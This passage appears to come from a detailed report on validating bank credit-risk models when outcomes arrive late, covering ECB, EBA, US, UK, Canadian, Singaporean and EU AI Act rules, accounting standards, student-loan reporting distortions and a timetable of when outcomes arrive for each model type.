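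EAD is hard to estimate for credit cards and overdrafts because people often borrow more as they get into trouble. The Basel Committee requires banks to link each default to what they knew 12 months earlier. For example, a cardholder with a €5,000 limit might owe €2,000 in May 2026 and €4,500 when they default in May 2027. The bank knows the EAD as soon as the default happens, but only for customers who default.

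LGD takes longest to measure because it depends on what the bank recovers after the default. The Committee defines the loss in economic terms, so the bank must discount late payments and include the cost of collecting them. Suppose a borrower defaults owing €8,000. The bank spends €300 on collection at the start, receives €1,000 after six months and €2,000 after 18 months, and then stops collecting. Discounted at 5% a year, the recoveries are worth about €2,830, so the LGD is about 68%. If the bank had calculated the LGD after a year, before the second payment, the result would have been 92%.

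The ECB tests an LGD estimate in the year the recovery ends. A recovery ends when the borrower has repaid in full or returned to normal status, when the bank has written off the debt or expects to take no further steps, or when the recovery has lasted longer than the bank's policy allows. Suppose a bank makes a loan in January 2026, the borrower defaults in May, and the bank writes off the debt in September 2028. The case enters the test for 2028, whose results arrive in 2029, three years after the bank made the loan.

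The bank applies its current LGD model to the facts as they stood before each default. It can therefore back-test a new model in its first year, using defaults that happened long before the model existed. The back-test will overstate the model's accuracy if the developers built the model on the same defaults.

### Unfinished recoveries

Leaving open cases out of the LGD back-test avoids guesswork but can bias the sample. Some borrowers catch up within months and cost the bank little, while the worst cases can take years to close. If a portfolio's size is stable, each year's closures include old, slow cases as well as recent, quick ones. A growing portfolio has more recent defaults than old ones, so the quick and usually cheaper cases are over-represented. Our lender's first defaults occur in May 2026, and the cases closed by December would mostly be those of borrowers who had caught up.

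The ECB collects separate figures on open cases, including their number, their average time in default and the bank's best estimate of the expected loss. Supervisors can use these figures to see whether a backlog is building, but the return does not compare the loss estimates with any outcome.

When banks estimate LGD, as opposed to testing it, they cannot ignore unfinished cases. Under the 2017 guidelines on PD and LGD from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules and guidance for supervisors across the EU, banks should include recent defaults in their estimation data. They should estimate what they will still recover on each unfinished case and add a margin of conservatism for the uncertainty.

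That estimate is weakest in the first months after default, when the bank has little information. The ECB's *Guide to internal models* (2026) therefore lets banks set a minimum period of up to 12 months before a default counts towards the average LGD. The bank must justify the period and still take account of any relevant information it gets sooner, such as a change in the kind of borrower who defaults. The default of 16 May 2026 could stay out of the average until May 2027. If it were one of many defaults among customers from a new price-comparison website, the bank would have to consider them before then.

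Banks must also set a maximum length for recoveries, based on how fast money has come in on similar loans, and treat longer cases as closed. Otherwise a bank could keep a five-year-old debt open and still assume that most of the money would arrive.

For loans already in default, the Basel Committee requires a bank to make a best estimate of the expected loss in current conditions and to set an LGD that allows for further unexpected losses during the recovery. The difference between the two determines the capital the bank must hold against the loan before it knows the final loss.

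### The yearly return to the ECB

Each bank chooses its own validation methods, so results are hard to compare across banks. The ECB therefore requires large banks with approved credit-risk models to run a common set of tests each year and submit the results with their own validation reports. The ECB's instructions for these tests are not legally binding, but it issues a formal decision that obliges each bank to report.

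For PD models, a bank reports the number of customers, the number of defaults and the estimated PD for each grade, with the result of a prescribed statistical test. It also compares the model's current AUC with its AUC when the developers first validated it. For LGD models, it compares estimated and actual losses on defaults whose recovery closed during the year.

Other parts of the return need no outcomes. The bank reports how many customers have missing or out-of-date ratings, how often staff overrode the model, and how far customers moved between grades. For LGD it also calculates the population stability index, which measures how far the distribution of estimates has shifted since the start of the year. The bank could produce most of these figures for a model in use for only a few months.

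The validators then grade the model on a four-point scale. A deficiency is "major" if it could change the bank's risk-weighted assets by at least 5%, and "severe" if it could change them by at least 10%. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's total exposures, adjusted for risk, and they determine its capital requirement.

Banks file everything through an online portal, with one spreadsheet for each IRB model. Automatic checks mark each file as valid or flag a problem, and show whether the bank must resubmit it, according to the ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024). Supervisors can ask for more detail if the figures are inconsistent. Banks must also report validation results for approved models of market risk and counterparty risk, the risk that the other party to a trade fails to pay.

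In its guide, the ECB says that before validators file, they should back-test every model once a year and fully validate important ones at least every three years. A full validation adds work such as re-estimating the model on newer data to see whether the weights on its variables change. The bank should set numerical thresholds for back-testing, rank-ordering, overrides and the stability of ratings. If a threshold is crossed, the bank should investigate, act if necessary, and inform senior management.

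The annual validation should take no more than a year from the reference date of the data to the approval of the results. For a test covering 2027, the bank could therefore approve the results as late as 31 December 2028, and it then has another month to send its report to the ECB. A supervisor might not see how well the ratings of 1 January 2027 performed until January 2029. Most banks probably finish sooner, but validation and reporting still add to the year spent observing defaults.

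The ECB takes the split between annual and full validation from the EBA's handbook on validating IRB rating systems. The EBA published the final version on 10 August 2023, and the ECB's June 2026 guide still cites that version. According to *EBA Supervisory Handbook on the Validation*, a summary by the consultancy iason, the EBA describes validation as a way to stop models producing inadequate results by effectively challenging them. This is close to the "effective challenge" of SR 11-7. For IRB models, the EBA extends the term "validation" to a broader set of activities and controls.

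### The public back-test

IRB banks must also publish a back-test of their PDs once a year, using table CR9 from the disclosure standards in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Credit risk* (2019). For each range of PDs, a bank reports its average estimated PD, its number of borrowers, the number that defaulted during the year, and the average yearly default rate over at least five years.

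The Committee chose a five-year average to give readers a more stable figure to compare with the PD. The average suits a long-run estimate but responds slowly to change. If the default rate were 4% for four years and 8% in the fifth, the average would be 4.8%. Readers can find the doubling by dividing the fifth year's defaults, excluding those of new borrowers, by the number of borrowers at the start of that year.

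CR9 has a separate column for new borrowers who took out a loan and defaulted within the same reporting year. The 800 borrowers missing from the calendar-year tests would appear there. But the PDs in the table are for borrowers who were already customers at the start of the year, so a reader would have no prediction to compare with the 800.

A bank can use any 12-month period for its back-test if it discloses which one. It must also describe the main features of its models, including why PDs and actual default rates have differed over at least the last three periods, and how long defaulted loans take to close. The time to close helps outsiders judge how old the evidence behind the bank's LGD estimates is.

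### The euro area and the United States in 2026

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation is binding on euro area banks and requires them to compare actual default rates with estimated PDs at least once a year. The ECB's guide explains how the ECB interprets that law, but supervisory guides create no legal obligations, as the ECB (2026) emphasised in *ECB streamlines supervisory guidance to improve clarity and transparency*. In the June 2026 edition of the guide, the ECB removed its material on conversion factors, which banks use to estimate EAD on undrawn credit lines, because the EBA is preparing guidelines on the subject.

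The ECB has also changed how it approves new versions of models. In 2025 it carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models, more than 90% of them at banks' request, and a bank could wait a long time to replace a model it knew to be weak. In March 2026 the ECB announced a faster route in *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (ECB, 2026). If the new version lowers a bank's risk weights, the bank can start using it quickly, but a floor limits how much capital the bank saves until the ECB has investigated on site. The standard process remains available for sensitive cases.

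Under the fast route, a bank can begin using a model before its supervisor has examined it thoroughly, much as a lender uses a scorecard before its loans mature. The floor is a compensating control because it removes part of the benefit of an estimate that proves too low. It does less to control the lending decisions that the bank makes with the new ratings in the meantime.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC proposed in March 2026 to stop large banks from using their own models to calculate capital for credit risk and operational risk (losses from events such as fraud and system failures). Until a final rule replaces the existing capital regulations, those banks must validate their models on an ongoing basis. That validation must cover the three elements in SR 11-7, which include process verification, benchmarking and back-testing.

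The proposal would remove that obligation along with the models. Large banks would still have to back-test the models they use to set capital for trading losses, which can be checked against new results each day. Regulation B and the ban on unsafe or unsound practices would still apply to lending models. A PD model that a bank kept for pricing loans or estimating losses would fall under SR 26-2, which makes back-testing optional.

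The case for the change is reasonable. If a bank's PDs no longer affect its capital, it loses the main incentive to understate them, and supervisors have less reason to prescribe how it tests them. However, IRB banks must keep years of data on ratings, defaults and recoveries to retain their permission, and those records let them test a new model before its own loans mature. A US bank released from this requirement could keep less data, and might not have enough to test its next model this way.

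## Other rules that reach the same models

A lending scorecard can fall under several other sets of rules, whether or not the lender uses it to set capital. Supervisors in Britain, Canada and Singapore have written their own guidance on models or AI. Fair-lending law, accounting standards and the EU's AI Act also apply, including to lenders that are not banks.

### Supervisory guidance in Britain, Canada and Singapore

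In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) as supervisory statement SS1/23. SS1/23 applies to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate capital with an internal model. A firm with permission for one kind of model must apply the principles to all its models, so a bank that uses an internal model only for trading-risk capital must also apply them to its personal-loan scorecard. The statement does not cover lenders without such permission or UK branches of foreign banks.

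Under the PRA's principles, firms sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity, and the tier determines how often they monitor and revalidate each one. The PRA sets no minimum interval. Developers propose a set of monitoring tests before launch, and the firm then measures the model against thresholds based on those tests. The PRA includes benchmarking and the analysis of overrides in monitoring, but the US agencies left both out of their 2026 description of it. The firm must also assess its whole framework against the principles once a year, and a named senior manager is accountable for the result.

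The PRA does not discuss outcomes that arrive late. It does ask firms that build a model on unrepresentative data to reflect the extra uncertainty in the model's tier, and to document and validate any proxies. Those requests concern the data used to build a model, not the wait for outcomes after launch. For vendor models, the PRA wants firms to carry out outcomes analysis "using their own outcomes". A bank that adopted a bureau score in January will not have those outcomes by December.

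Another passage is more useful while a bank waits for outcomes. Under it, a firm should consider restricting a model if tests show that it has significantly breached its performance limits or is likely to. If the January cohort had twice the expected number of borrowers 30 days behind by April, a bank could cap its lending in band 1 that month and cite this passage.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) SS1/23 sets out expectations rather than rules. It has been in effect since 17 May 2024, and the PRA amended it slightly in April 2026. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) told firms with internal models to judge their stress-testing models against SS1/23.

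From 1 May 2027, *Guideline E-23* from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including foreign bank branches, insurers, and trust and loan companies. Until then, a 2017 version covers only deposit-taking institutions. Neither version covers lenders that only a province regulates, including most credit unions.

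OSFI's definition of a model covers judgement as well as statistics. Firms asked for a narrower definition, but OSFI kept it "intentionally broad", according to the covering letter to its *Guideline E-23*. To exclude a scorecard in Canada, a bank would have to show that the scorecard carried negligible risk. Simplicity would not be enough, as it might be under SR 26-2.

Canadian institutions will have to set how often they monitor each class of model, define the thresholds for a breach and plan for models that fail. They can track some of what OSFI wants without outcome data, such as changes in input data, in how staff use the model and in the product itself. When firms with hundreds of models asked how often to review them, OSFI declined to give a number and left the frequency to depend on each model's risk rating.

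OSFI also doesn't address late outcomes, but it lets an institution approve a model with known weaknesses if "compensating mitigants" are in place. The guideline's examples include reserves against potential losses and a more conservative model. A lender could therefore price its loans as if 5% of borrowers would default, instead of the predicted 4%, until the first cohorts are complete. OSFI also accepts a justification from the people responsible for the model in place of mitigants. That alternative is much weaker, because the justification could be little more than the lender's wish to keep lending.

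Singapore's guidance covers AI rather than models in general. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued it on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). It clearly covers a machine-learning scorecard but might not cover a simple points table.

*MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. The later date appears to apply to monitoring. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists controls over the AI life cycle among the 2028 requirements, and MAS's November 2025 consultation draft counted monitoring as one of those controls.

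MAS's main expectations are board oversight, managing risk across the life cycle, managing third-party AI, and proportionality. MAS sets no monitoring frequency in them and gives no instructions for late outcomes, leaving each institution to judge what suits the nature and scale of its AI use. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can take a breach into account when assessing how risky an institution is.

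### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores as "high-risk". Fraud-detection systems are exempt and, according to a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act), so are models used to calculate banks' capital. Systems that score companies are also outside this category.

Some ordinary scorecards may fall outside the Act because they are not AI systems as it defines them. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition can be read to exclude long-established methods such as logistic regression, the usual technique for scorecards. But the guidelines are not binding, and the relevant wording concerns mathematical optimisation, so a bank would be taking a risk if it relied on them.

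The Act divides monitoring between providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, who use it. A bank that builds its own scorecard is both. Under Article 72, a provider must have a written plan for "post-market monitoring". It must also actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The Act sets no interval for these checks and has no provision for outcomes that take a year to arrive.

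Under Article 26, a deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and send the provider relevant information. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. For example, if a lender found that a fault in the data feed was causing its purchased scorecard to reject applicants from one ethnic group, it would have to stop using the scorecard without waiting to see who defaults.

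Under the Act, a bank subject to EU rules on internal governance meets the deployer's basic monitoring duty by following those rules. A bank that is a provider still needs a post-market plan, but can build it into its existing monitoring if the result protects people equally well. The European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on lending already ask banks to keep monitoring the performance of automated credit models. A non-bank lender that is not subject to such governance rules has to meet the deployer's duty directly.

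These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law published on 24 July moved the date for credit assessment to 2 December 2027, the legal news site National Law Review reported. The law firm Cooley says the amendment came into force on 27 July. Under the Act's transitional rule, a system already in use on the start date falls under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

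Unlike the supervisory texts, the Act is law, and a deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Revalidation under Regulation B

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars US lenders, both banks and non-banks, from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Age is a partial exception because older borrowers tend to default less often. A lender may award points for age if its scorecard qualifies as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" and does not deduct points from applicants aged 62 or over because of their age.

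To award points for age under Regulation B, a lender must build its scorecard on a sample of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period and validate it by accepted statistical methods. The lender must also revalidate the scorecard periodically and adjust it as needed to keep its predictive power. If it neglects revalidation, the points it awards for age become unlawful discrimination. Applicants can sue for actual damages, and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 each. Failing to revalidate a scorecard that ignores age does not violate Regulation B.

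According to the regulation's official commentary, a lender must revalidate often enough to meet recognised professional standards, and must review the scorecard's performance periodically. The regulation does not fix an interval. Under the commentary, the lender can do the review by calculating the delinquency rate in each score band or by comparing recent applicants with the population on which it validated the scorecard.

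Comparing applicants requires no outcomes, so the lender could do it in the first month, but it would detect only input drift, not concept drift. The commentary gives each method as an example of a sufficient review. A cautious lender would do both, starting with early arrears by band and repeating the analysis as the loans mature.

Regulation B also explicitly covers lenders with no track record. A lender that buys a scorecard and cannot yet validate it on its own loans must do so "when sufficient credit experience becomes available". If the scorecard fails, it no longer qualifies for that lender. The regulation does not define "sufficient", but it is unusual among binding rules in allowing for late outcomes.

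### Expected losses in the accounts

Accounting rules require lenders to deduct expected losses from the value of their loans before the losses occur. IFRS 9, the international standard for financial instruments, applies to the consolidated accounts of listed EU companies and in most other large economies. The US counterpart, CECL (current expected credit losses), applies to companies that report under US accounting principles, including non-bank lenders.

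Under IFRS 9, a lender first counts the losses it expects from defaults in the next 12 months. If a loan's credit risk rises significantly, the lender switches to the losses it expects over the loan's whole life. The standard presumes such a rise once a payment is more than 30 days late. Under CECL, the lender counts expected losses over the loan's whole life from the start.

Suppose the 5,000 January loans average $10,000, borrowers who default still owe the full amount, and the lender loses 60% of it. With 200 defaults predicted in the first year, the IFRS 9 allowance is about $1.2 million. If the lender expects another 150 defaults in later years, the CECL allowance is about $2.1 million. Both figures leave out discounting. The lender needs an allowance for its first set of accounts after making the loans, but the actual losses will take years to emerge.

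IFRS 9 requires a lender to "regularly review the methodology and assumptions" behind its estimates to reduce any differences from actual losses. The lender must therefore compare estimates with outcomes, though the standard sets no frequency. US lenders must update their loss allowance at every reporting date. In a 2020 policy statement, the US banking agencies suggested comparing estimates with actual write-offs, both in total and for each portfolio. Public companies must also disclose write-offs by the year they made the loans, so investors can follow the losses on each year's loans separately.

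A lender with too little loss experience of its own may use that of similar lenders under IFRS 9, or external data under CECL. Under both standards, it must adjust past figures for current conditions and for forecasts it can support. The auditor is the person most likely to ask for evidence. An auditor reviewing the accounts for 31 December 2026 will see 60,000 loans but no complete cohort, so the lender will have to defend its 4% default rate with older loans, peers' results and early arrears.

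### The duties side by side

| Rule | Who must comply | Monitoring and frequency | If outcomes are late or missing | Force and status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS1/23 | UK firms with an approved internal capital model | Tests against preset thresholds; frequency set by model tier | No specific passage; overlays and limits on use | Expectations, in effect |
| E-23 | All federally regulated Canadian institutions | Track performance, use and inputs; frequency set by risk rating | No specific passage; mitigants or a justification | Expectations, from 1 May 2027 |
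| MAS guidelines | Financial institutions in Singapore that use AI | Manage risk across the life cycle, in proportion to risk | Not among the main expectations | Expectations, phased in from October 2027 to October 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI that scores individuals for credit | Planned monitoring throughout the system's life; no interval | No specific passage | Law, from 2 December 2027 |
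| Regulation B | US lenders that award points for age | Revalidate "periodically" | Compare applicant populations; validate a bought scorecard later | Law, in effect |
| IFRS 9 | Companies reporting under international standards | Review methods against actual losses "regularly" | Use similar lenders' experience | Accounting standard, in effect |
| CECL | Companies reporting under US standards | Update the estimate at every reporting date | Use external data | Accounting standard, in effect |

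Suppose the lender with the January 2026 scorecard is a US bank with $50 billion in assets. SR 26-2 is relevant to it but not binding, and CECL obliges it to estimate losses every quarter. Of these rules, only Regulation B obliges the bank to revalidate the scorecard itself, and only if the scorecard awards points for age. By December 2026 the bank could complete both reviews in the commentary, using that year's applicants and the early arrears in each band. It would have to label the arrears as provisional because they would come from incomplete cohorts.

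A US non-bank lender is outside SR 26-2, although a bank that funds its loans may impose similar standards by contract. CECL applies if the lender reports under US accounting principles, and Regulation B applies either way. If the lender bought its scorecard and the scorecard uses age, the lender must also decide when it has enough experience to validate the scorecard. It could use the 1,000 bad accounts that modellers usually want for building a scorecard as a yardstick. At the predicted rate of 200 defaults a month, its complete cohorts will contain that many at the end of May 2027. It could reasonably start validating earlier, since checking a scorecard takes fewer defaults than building one.

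An EU bank that reports under IFRS 9 must review its loss estimates under that standard. If it also uses the scorecard for capital under the IRB approach, it must back-test the scorecard every year. The AI Act's duties start to apply on 2 December 2027, but they will not cover the existing scorecard unless the bank significantly changes its design after that date. The bank's last 2026 cohort closes at the end of that month, when the bank will first have a full year of results for redeveloping the model. If the bank redevelops it then, the new version will probably fall under the Act, and the bank will need a post-market monitoring plan before using it to make its first loan.

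## How long outcomes take for each kind of model

Most of these rules let a bank decide how often to check a model, but to decide sensibly it has to know when the model's outcomes will arrive. The wait ranges from about ten days for most card fraud to more than eight years for lifetime loan losses. The first step is a timetable showing when outcomes arrive for every model the bank uses.

### Setting the dates for one model

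The bank starts with the outcome the model predicts and the performance window. For the lender's scorecard, these are a payment 90 days past due and 12 months. The bank then adds the reporting lag, the time between an event and its appearance in the bank's test data. Suppose the lender extracts a repayment file at the end of each month and finishes checking it on the 15th of the next. The January 2026 cohort closes on 31 January 2027, so the lender can first test it on 15 February. If the lender also wanted to count defaults on its customers' other debts, it would depend on the credit bureaus, whose records lenders usually update monthly, according to the FDIC.

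One complete cohort may still be too small for some tests. In band 1, the lender expects 100 defaults among the 1,000 January loans, and chance alone would usually put the number between about 81 and 119. If the true rate were double, one cohort would be enough to show it. In band 5, the safest, the lender expects only 7 defaults, and chance would usually put the number between 2 and 12. If the true rate there were double, the lender would still see 12 or fewer about one time in three and miss the change. With three cohorts, it would miss the doubling less than one time in 20. The lender can therefore test the overall default rate on 15 February 2027 but needs to wait until 15 April 2027 to test band 5.

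Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), a study of models that learn from a continuous stream of data, divides the outcome delay by the time a change takes to run its course. It treats a ratio of 0.25 as safe, because the outcomes arrive before the new pattern has replaced the old one. At 1 the outcomes reflect a mixture of the two, and at 2 the old pattern has gone before its outcomes appear. For a lender that waits 12 months for outcomes, the ratio is 0.25 if borrowers' behaviour changes over four years and 2 if it changes over six months. The study simulated its changes, so their durations were known. A lender learns how long a change took only afterwards, so it can use the ratio to compare its models but not to warn of a change in progress.

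### Card fraud

Published delays for fraud range from an hour to six months, largely because researchers count different events. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in a working detection system, 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and the large majority within a week to ten days. More than 90% of accounts had another transaction within a day, so a bank often has new evidence about a card well before anyone confirms the fraud.

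Online merchants often learn of fraud through a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the payment back. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) attributes the delay to the time cardholders need to notice the fraud and file a dispute. Solozobov tested waits of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 transactions, but these were simulation settings, not measured delays. Solozobov also reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model.

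A merchant has to wait that long because it can't count a payment as genuine until customers have had time to complain. The ten-day figure covers only frauds that someone caught, so a bank that treats every other payment as genuine on day 11 will mislabel some frauds.

### Loans and mortgages

Lenders choose different windows for application scorecards. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) gives 6 and 12 months as examples. At an OCC (2006) workshop, a presenter compared default rates by score at 15 months, and FICO scores use 24 months. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* gives a range of 12 to 36 months, which it ties to the maturity of the loan without citing a source. A lender does not have to wait until maturity, but a shorter window can miss many defaults. If the lender expects 200 of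 the January borrowers to default in the first year and 150 to default later, a 12-month window misses 43% of them.

If the lender also used the scorecard's PDs for capital and tested them by calendar year, the first test would start on 1 January 2027, because the scorecard had no customers at the start of 2026.

For LGD, suppose the lender closes every recovery after 36 months. The first defaults on the January loans occur in May 2026, so the lender may not know the final loss on some of them until May 2029.

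Lifetime expected losses take even longer to check. If the January loans run for five years, the last instalment is due in January 2031. A borrower who misses it defaults at the start of May, and recovery could last until May 2034. The lender can compare each year's write-offs with its forecast before then, but it can't check the total until the whole period ends.

A mortgage prepayment model estimates how many borrowers will repay early. Early repayment costs the bank interest it expected to earn, and the bank sees each one when it happens. With 20,000 mortgages and a predicted rate of 6% a year, it would expect about 103 early repayments in the first month. However, many borrowers repay early because they can refinance at a lower rate. If the bank starts using the model while interest rates are rising, the forecasts may be right every month for three years without showing whether the model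 can predict how many borrowers will repay early when rates fall.

### Late, incomplete, altered or suppressed

Delay alone does little damage to a test of a model's performance. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), this holds when neither the length of the delay nor which outcomes arrive depends on the model's decision or on the outcome. Under that condition, a fraud team that receives all its results ten days late still has an accurate picture of how the model performed ten days ago.

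Loan outcomes don't meet that condition because defaults show up before successes. Suppose that by early December 2026, 150 of the 5,000 January borrowers have defaulted, 250 have repaid their loans, and the other 4,600 are still paying. If the lender calculated a default rate from the 400 finished loans, it would get 37.5%, which is too high. If it counted all the unfinished loans as good, it would get 3%, which is too low because more borrowers will default before the window closes. This problem resolves with time, provided that the lender doesn't treat an unfinished loan as a final result.

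Waiting longer does not help a bank judge a model if the bank's own actions changed the outcome. Suppose a model predicts that a cardholder who owes €2,000 will owe €4,500 at default. The bank reacts by cutting the credit limit to €2,500, and the customer defaults owing €2,500. The model appears to have overestimated the debt by €2,000, although its forecast might have been right if the limit had stayed the same. The cut might also have pushed the customer into default.

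When a bank declines an application or blocks a card payment, there is no outcome to observe. It can recover some of the missing evidence by not intervening with a small random group of customers, though this causes some extra losses. At a minimum, it should record the date and type of each intervention so that validators can analyse those accounts separately.

Finally, the records may be wrong. An account can look healthy because a clerk entered the wrong code, or because the law or a relief programme required the lender to report it that way. The best-documented case involves US student loans.

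### The student-loan records

Under the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law that Congress passed in March 2020, a lender that let a customer skip payments had to report the account to credit bureaus as current if the customer was up to date. If the customer was already behind, the lender had to report the account as delinquent until the customer caught up, according to the law firm Hunton's *CARES Act Imposes New Rules for Credit Reporting Under FCRA*. These rules applied retroactively to relief granted from 31 January 2020. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau repeated the duty to report certain accounts as current in its *Consumer Reporting FAQs Related to the CARES Act and COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020).

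Federal student-loan borrowers got more generous treatment. The government paused their payments for 43 months, until September 2023, and marked loans that were already delinquent as current. In late 2022 it marked defaulted loans as current too. The New York Fed's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), which uses records from the credit bureau Equifax, reports that the median credit score of borrowers who had been delinquent but not in default rose from 501 to 575 in a year.

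Banks lent more because borrowers' credit records looked cleaner. Cooper and Haddix (2025), in *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers' Credit Access*, found that scores rose by an average of 33 points for borrowers with an erased default, compared with 14 for other student-loan holders. By mid-2023, among people with good scores, card limits had grown by about $2,300 more for those with an erased default. Some of the improvement in borrowers' finances was real, since the pause freed an average of $280 a month for those who had been making payments, but erasing a default record does not make someone more likely to repay.

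Student loan payments resumed in October 2023, but for another 12 months the government kept missed payments off credit reports. Economists at the New York Fed combined government and credit bureau data to estimate the missing delinquencies. By September 2024, 9.7 million borrowers were more than 30 days behind, and they held 15.6% of all student debt. The official delinquency rate, which counts balances at least 90 days late, was below 1%.

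Reporting resumed, and in the first quarter of 2025 that official rate jumped to nearly 8%. The New York Fed's *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) reports that newly delinquent borrowers who had scored below 620 lost 74 points on average, those between 620 and 719 lost 140, and those above 720 lost 177. More than 2.2 million people lost over 100 points, and more than a million of them lost at least 150.

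A lender might have approved a borrower in mid-2024 with a score of 700 and no recorded missed payments, although she had paid nothing on her student loan since October 2023. The scorecard would have given her points for a clean record. A lender that saw her score collapse in early 2025 might have concluded that her finances had just deteriorated, when much of the change was in what the records showed. A model built from bureau data for 2020 to 2024 has the same error in its outcomes, because some borrowers who stopped paying are recorded as good.

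Defaults came later still, because a federal student loan defaults only after 270 days of missed payments. About 1 million borrowers defaulted in the last quarter of 2025 and another 2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to the New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026). Their average credit score had fallen from 567 to 476, and 56% of those with credit cards were behind on at least one. Some of these borrowers might have defaulted in 2021 without the pandemic payment pause, so a model that links defaults to economic conditions would match those defaults with the wrong year's conditions.

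Most lenders' direct losses are probably modest, since delinquent and defaulted student-loan borrowers hold only 2% of credit card balances. In the third quarter of 2026, 10.9% of student-loan balances were at least 90 days late, although fewer borrowers were newly falling behind, according to Farrington's *New York Fed* (2026), a news report on the bank's figures. However, credit records do not yet fully reflect borrowers' repayment problems. As of May, few of the 7 million borrowers in the defunct SAVE repayment plan had started paying again, so some of the lender's 2026 applicants may look safer than they are.

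Waiting would not have corrected any of these records. A lender can protect itself by keeping its own history of payments made and missed, flagging every account under relief, and testing whether its results change without the flagged accounts.

### The time it takes to replace a model

When a bank confirms a fault in a model, it often has to keep using the model until a replacement is ready. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied this deployment delay with BGL BNP Paribas, a Luxembourg bank that uses a model to accept or refuse transactions. The bank typically needs 10 days to learn an outcome and another 28 days to check a new model and put it into use.

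The researchers replayed 1.1 million of the bank's transactions to compare 16 ways of deciding when to retrain, scoring each on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.5909 when they ignored the delays and 0.5871 when they included them. A difference of 0.01 corresponded to about 3,000 transactions, so the gap between the two scores was roughly 1,100 transactions. Ignoring the delays overstated the benefit of retraining by up to 40%. In a test on electricity prices with the same delays, no retraining schedule did better than keeping the original model.

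Simonetto and colleagues also tested LendingClub loans, but with the same 10-day and 28-day delays. Real lenders wait far longer for outcomes, so delay probably does more harm in lending than it did in those tests.

Suppose the lender confirms on 1 March 2027 that its scorecard underestimates defaults. Rebuilding the scorecard takes two months, validating it two and installing it one, so the new version starts on 1 August. By then the lender has granted 95,000 loans with the old one, 30,000 of them after the January cohort closed. The newest loans used to build the replacement were granted in January 2026, so they are 18 months old when it starts. If the old scorecard still ranks borrowers well, the lender could act much sooner by raising the five predicted default rates without changing the points.

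### The timetable

The dates below assume that the bank starts using each model on 1 January 2026, on the terms described above. Some models will have no date, because the bank may never learn whether a money-laundering alert was right or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

| Model | Outcome | Performance window | Reporting lag | First cohort complete | First usable sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
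| Card fraud, from blocked cards | Bank blocks the card | About 10 days | 1 day | 10 February 2026 | 11 February 2026 |
| Card fraud, from chargebacks | Customer disputes the payment | 120 days (30 to 180 in simulation) | 1 day | 31 May 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| Application scorecard | 90 days past due | 12 months | 15 days | 31 January 2027 | 15 February 2027 overall; 15 April 2027 for band 5 |
| PD for capital | Default during the calendar year | 12 months from 1 January 2027 | 15 days | 31 December 2027 | 15 January 2028 for one year; several more years for a long-run average |
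| LGD | Final loss after recovery | Up to 36 months after default | 15 days | May 2029, for defaults in May 2026 | 15 June 2029 |
| Lifetime expected losses | All losses on the loan | Five years, plus up to 36 months of recovery | 15 days | May 2034 | 15 June 2034; yearly write-offs sooner |
| Mortgage prepayment | Early repayment | 1 month | 15 days | 31 January 2026 | 15 February 2026 for current interest rates; for lower rates, only after rates fall |

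## Whether the requirements assume outcomes that do not yet exist

The lender cannot test its scorecard against a complete cohort until 15 February 2027, but several of the rules described above call for monitoring from the first day. In an April 2026 paper, Solozobov argues that this is a gap in regulation. SR 11-7, the Basel rules, European guidelines on expected losses and the EU AI Act all call for continuing checks, but, according to the paper, they assume outcome data that do not yet exist when outcomes arrive late. Solozobov calls this a "compliance paradox" because a bank must show at all times that its monitoring is adequate, while the delay that makes monitoring necessary also delays the evidence.

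### The claim at its strongest

The delay continues after the first back-test. In January 2028 the lender will still be granting 5,000 loans a month, and about 60,000 recent loans will be inside their 12-month windows. Its newest complete results will be for people who borrowed a year earlier, so they will not show any concept drift since then. A bank therefore always claims more than it can know when it assures its supervisor that the scorecard works today.

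Solozobov also argues, more narrowly, that SR 11-7 did not define adequate evidence for periods when outcomes are missing. This point needs a separate answer, because regulators can allow for late outcomes without telling banks what evidence to use instead.

### A test designed for trading

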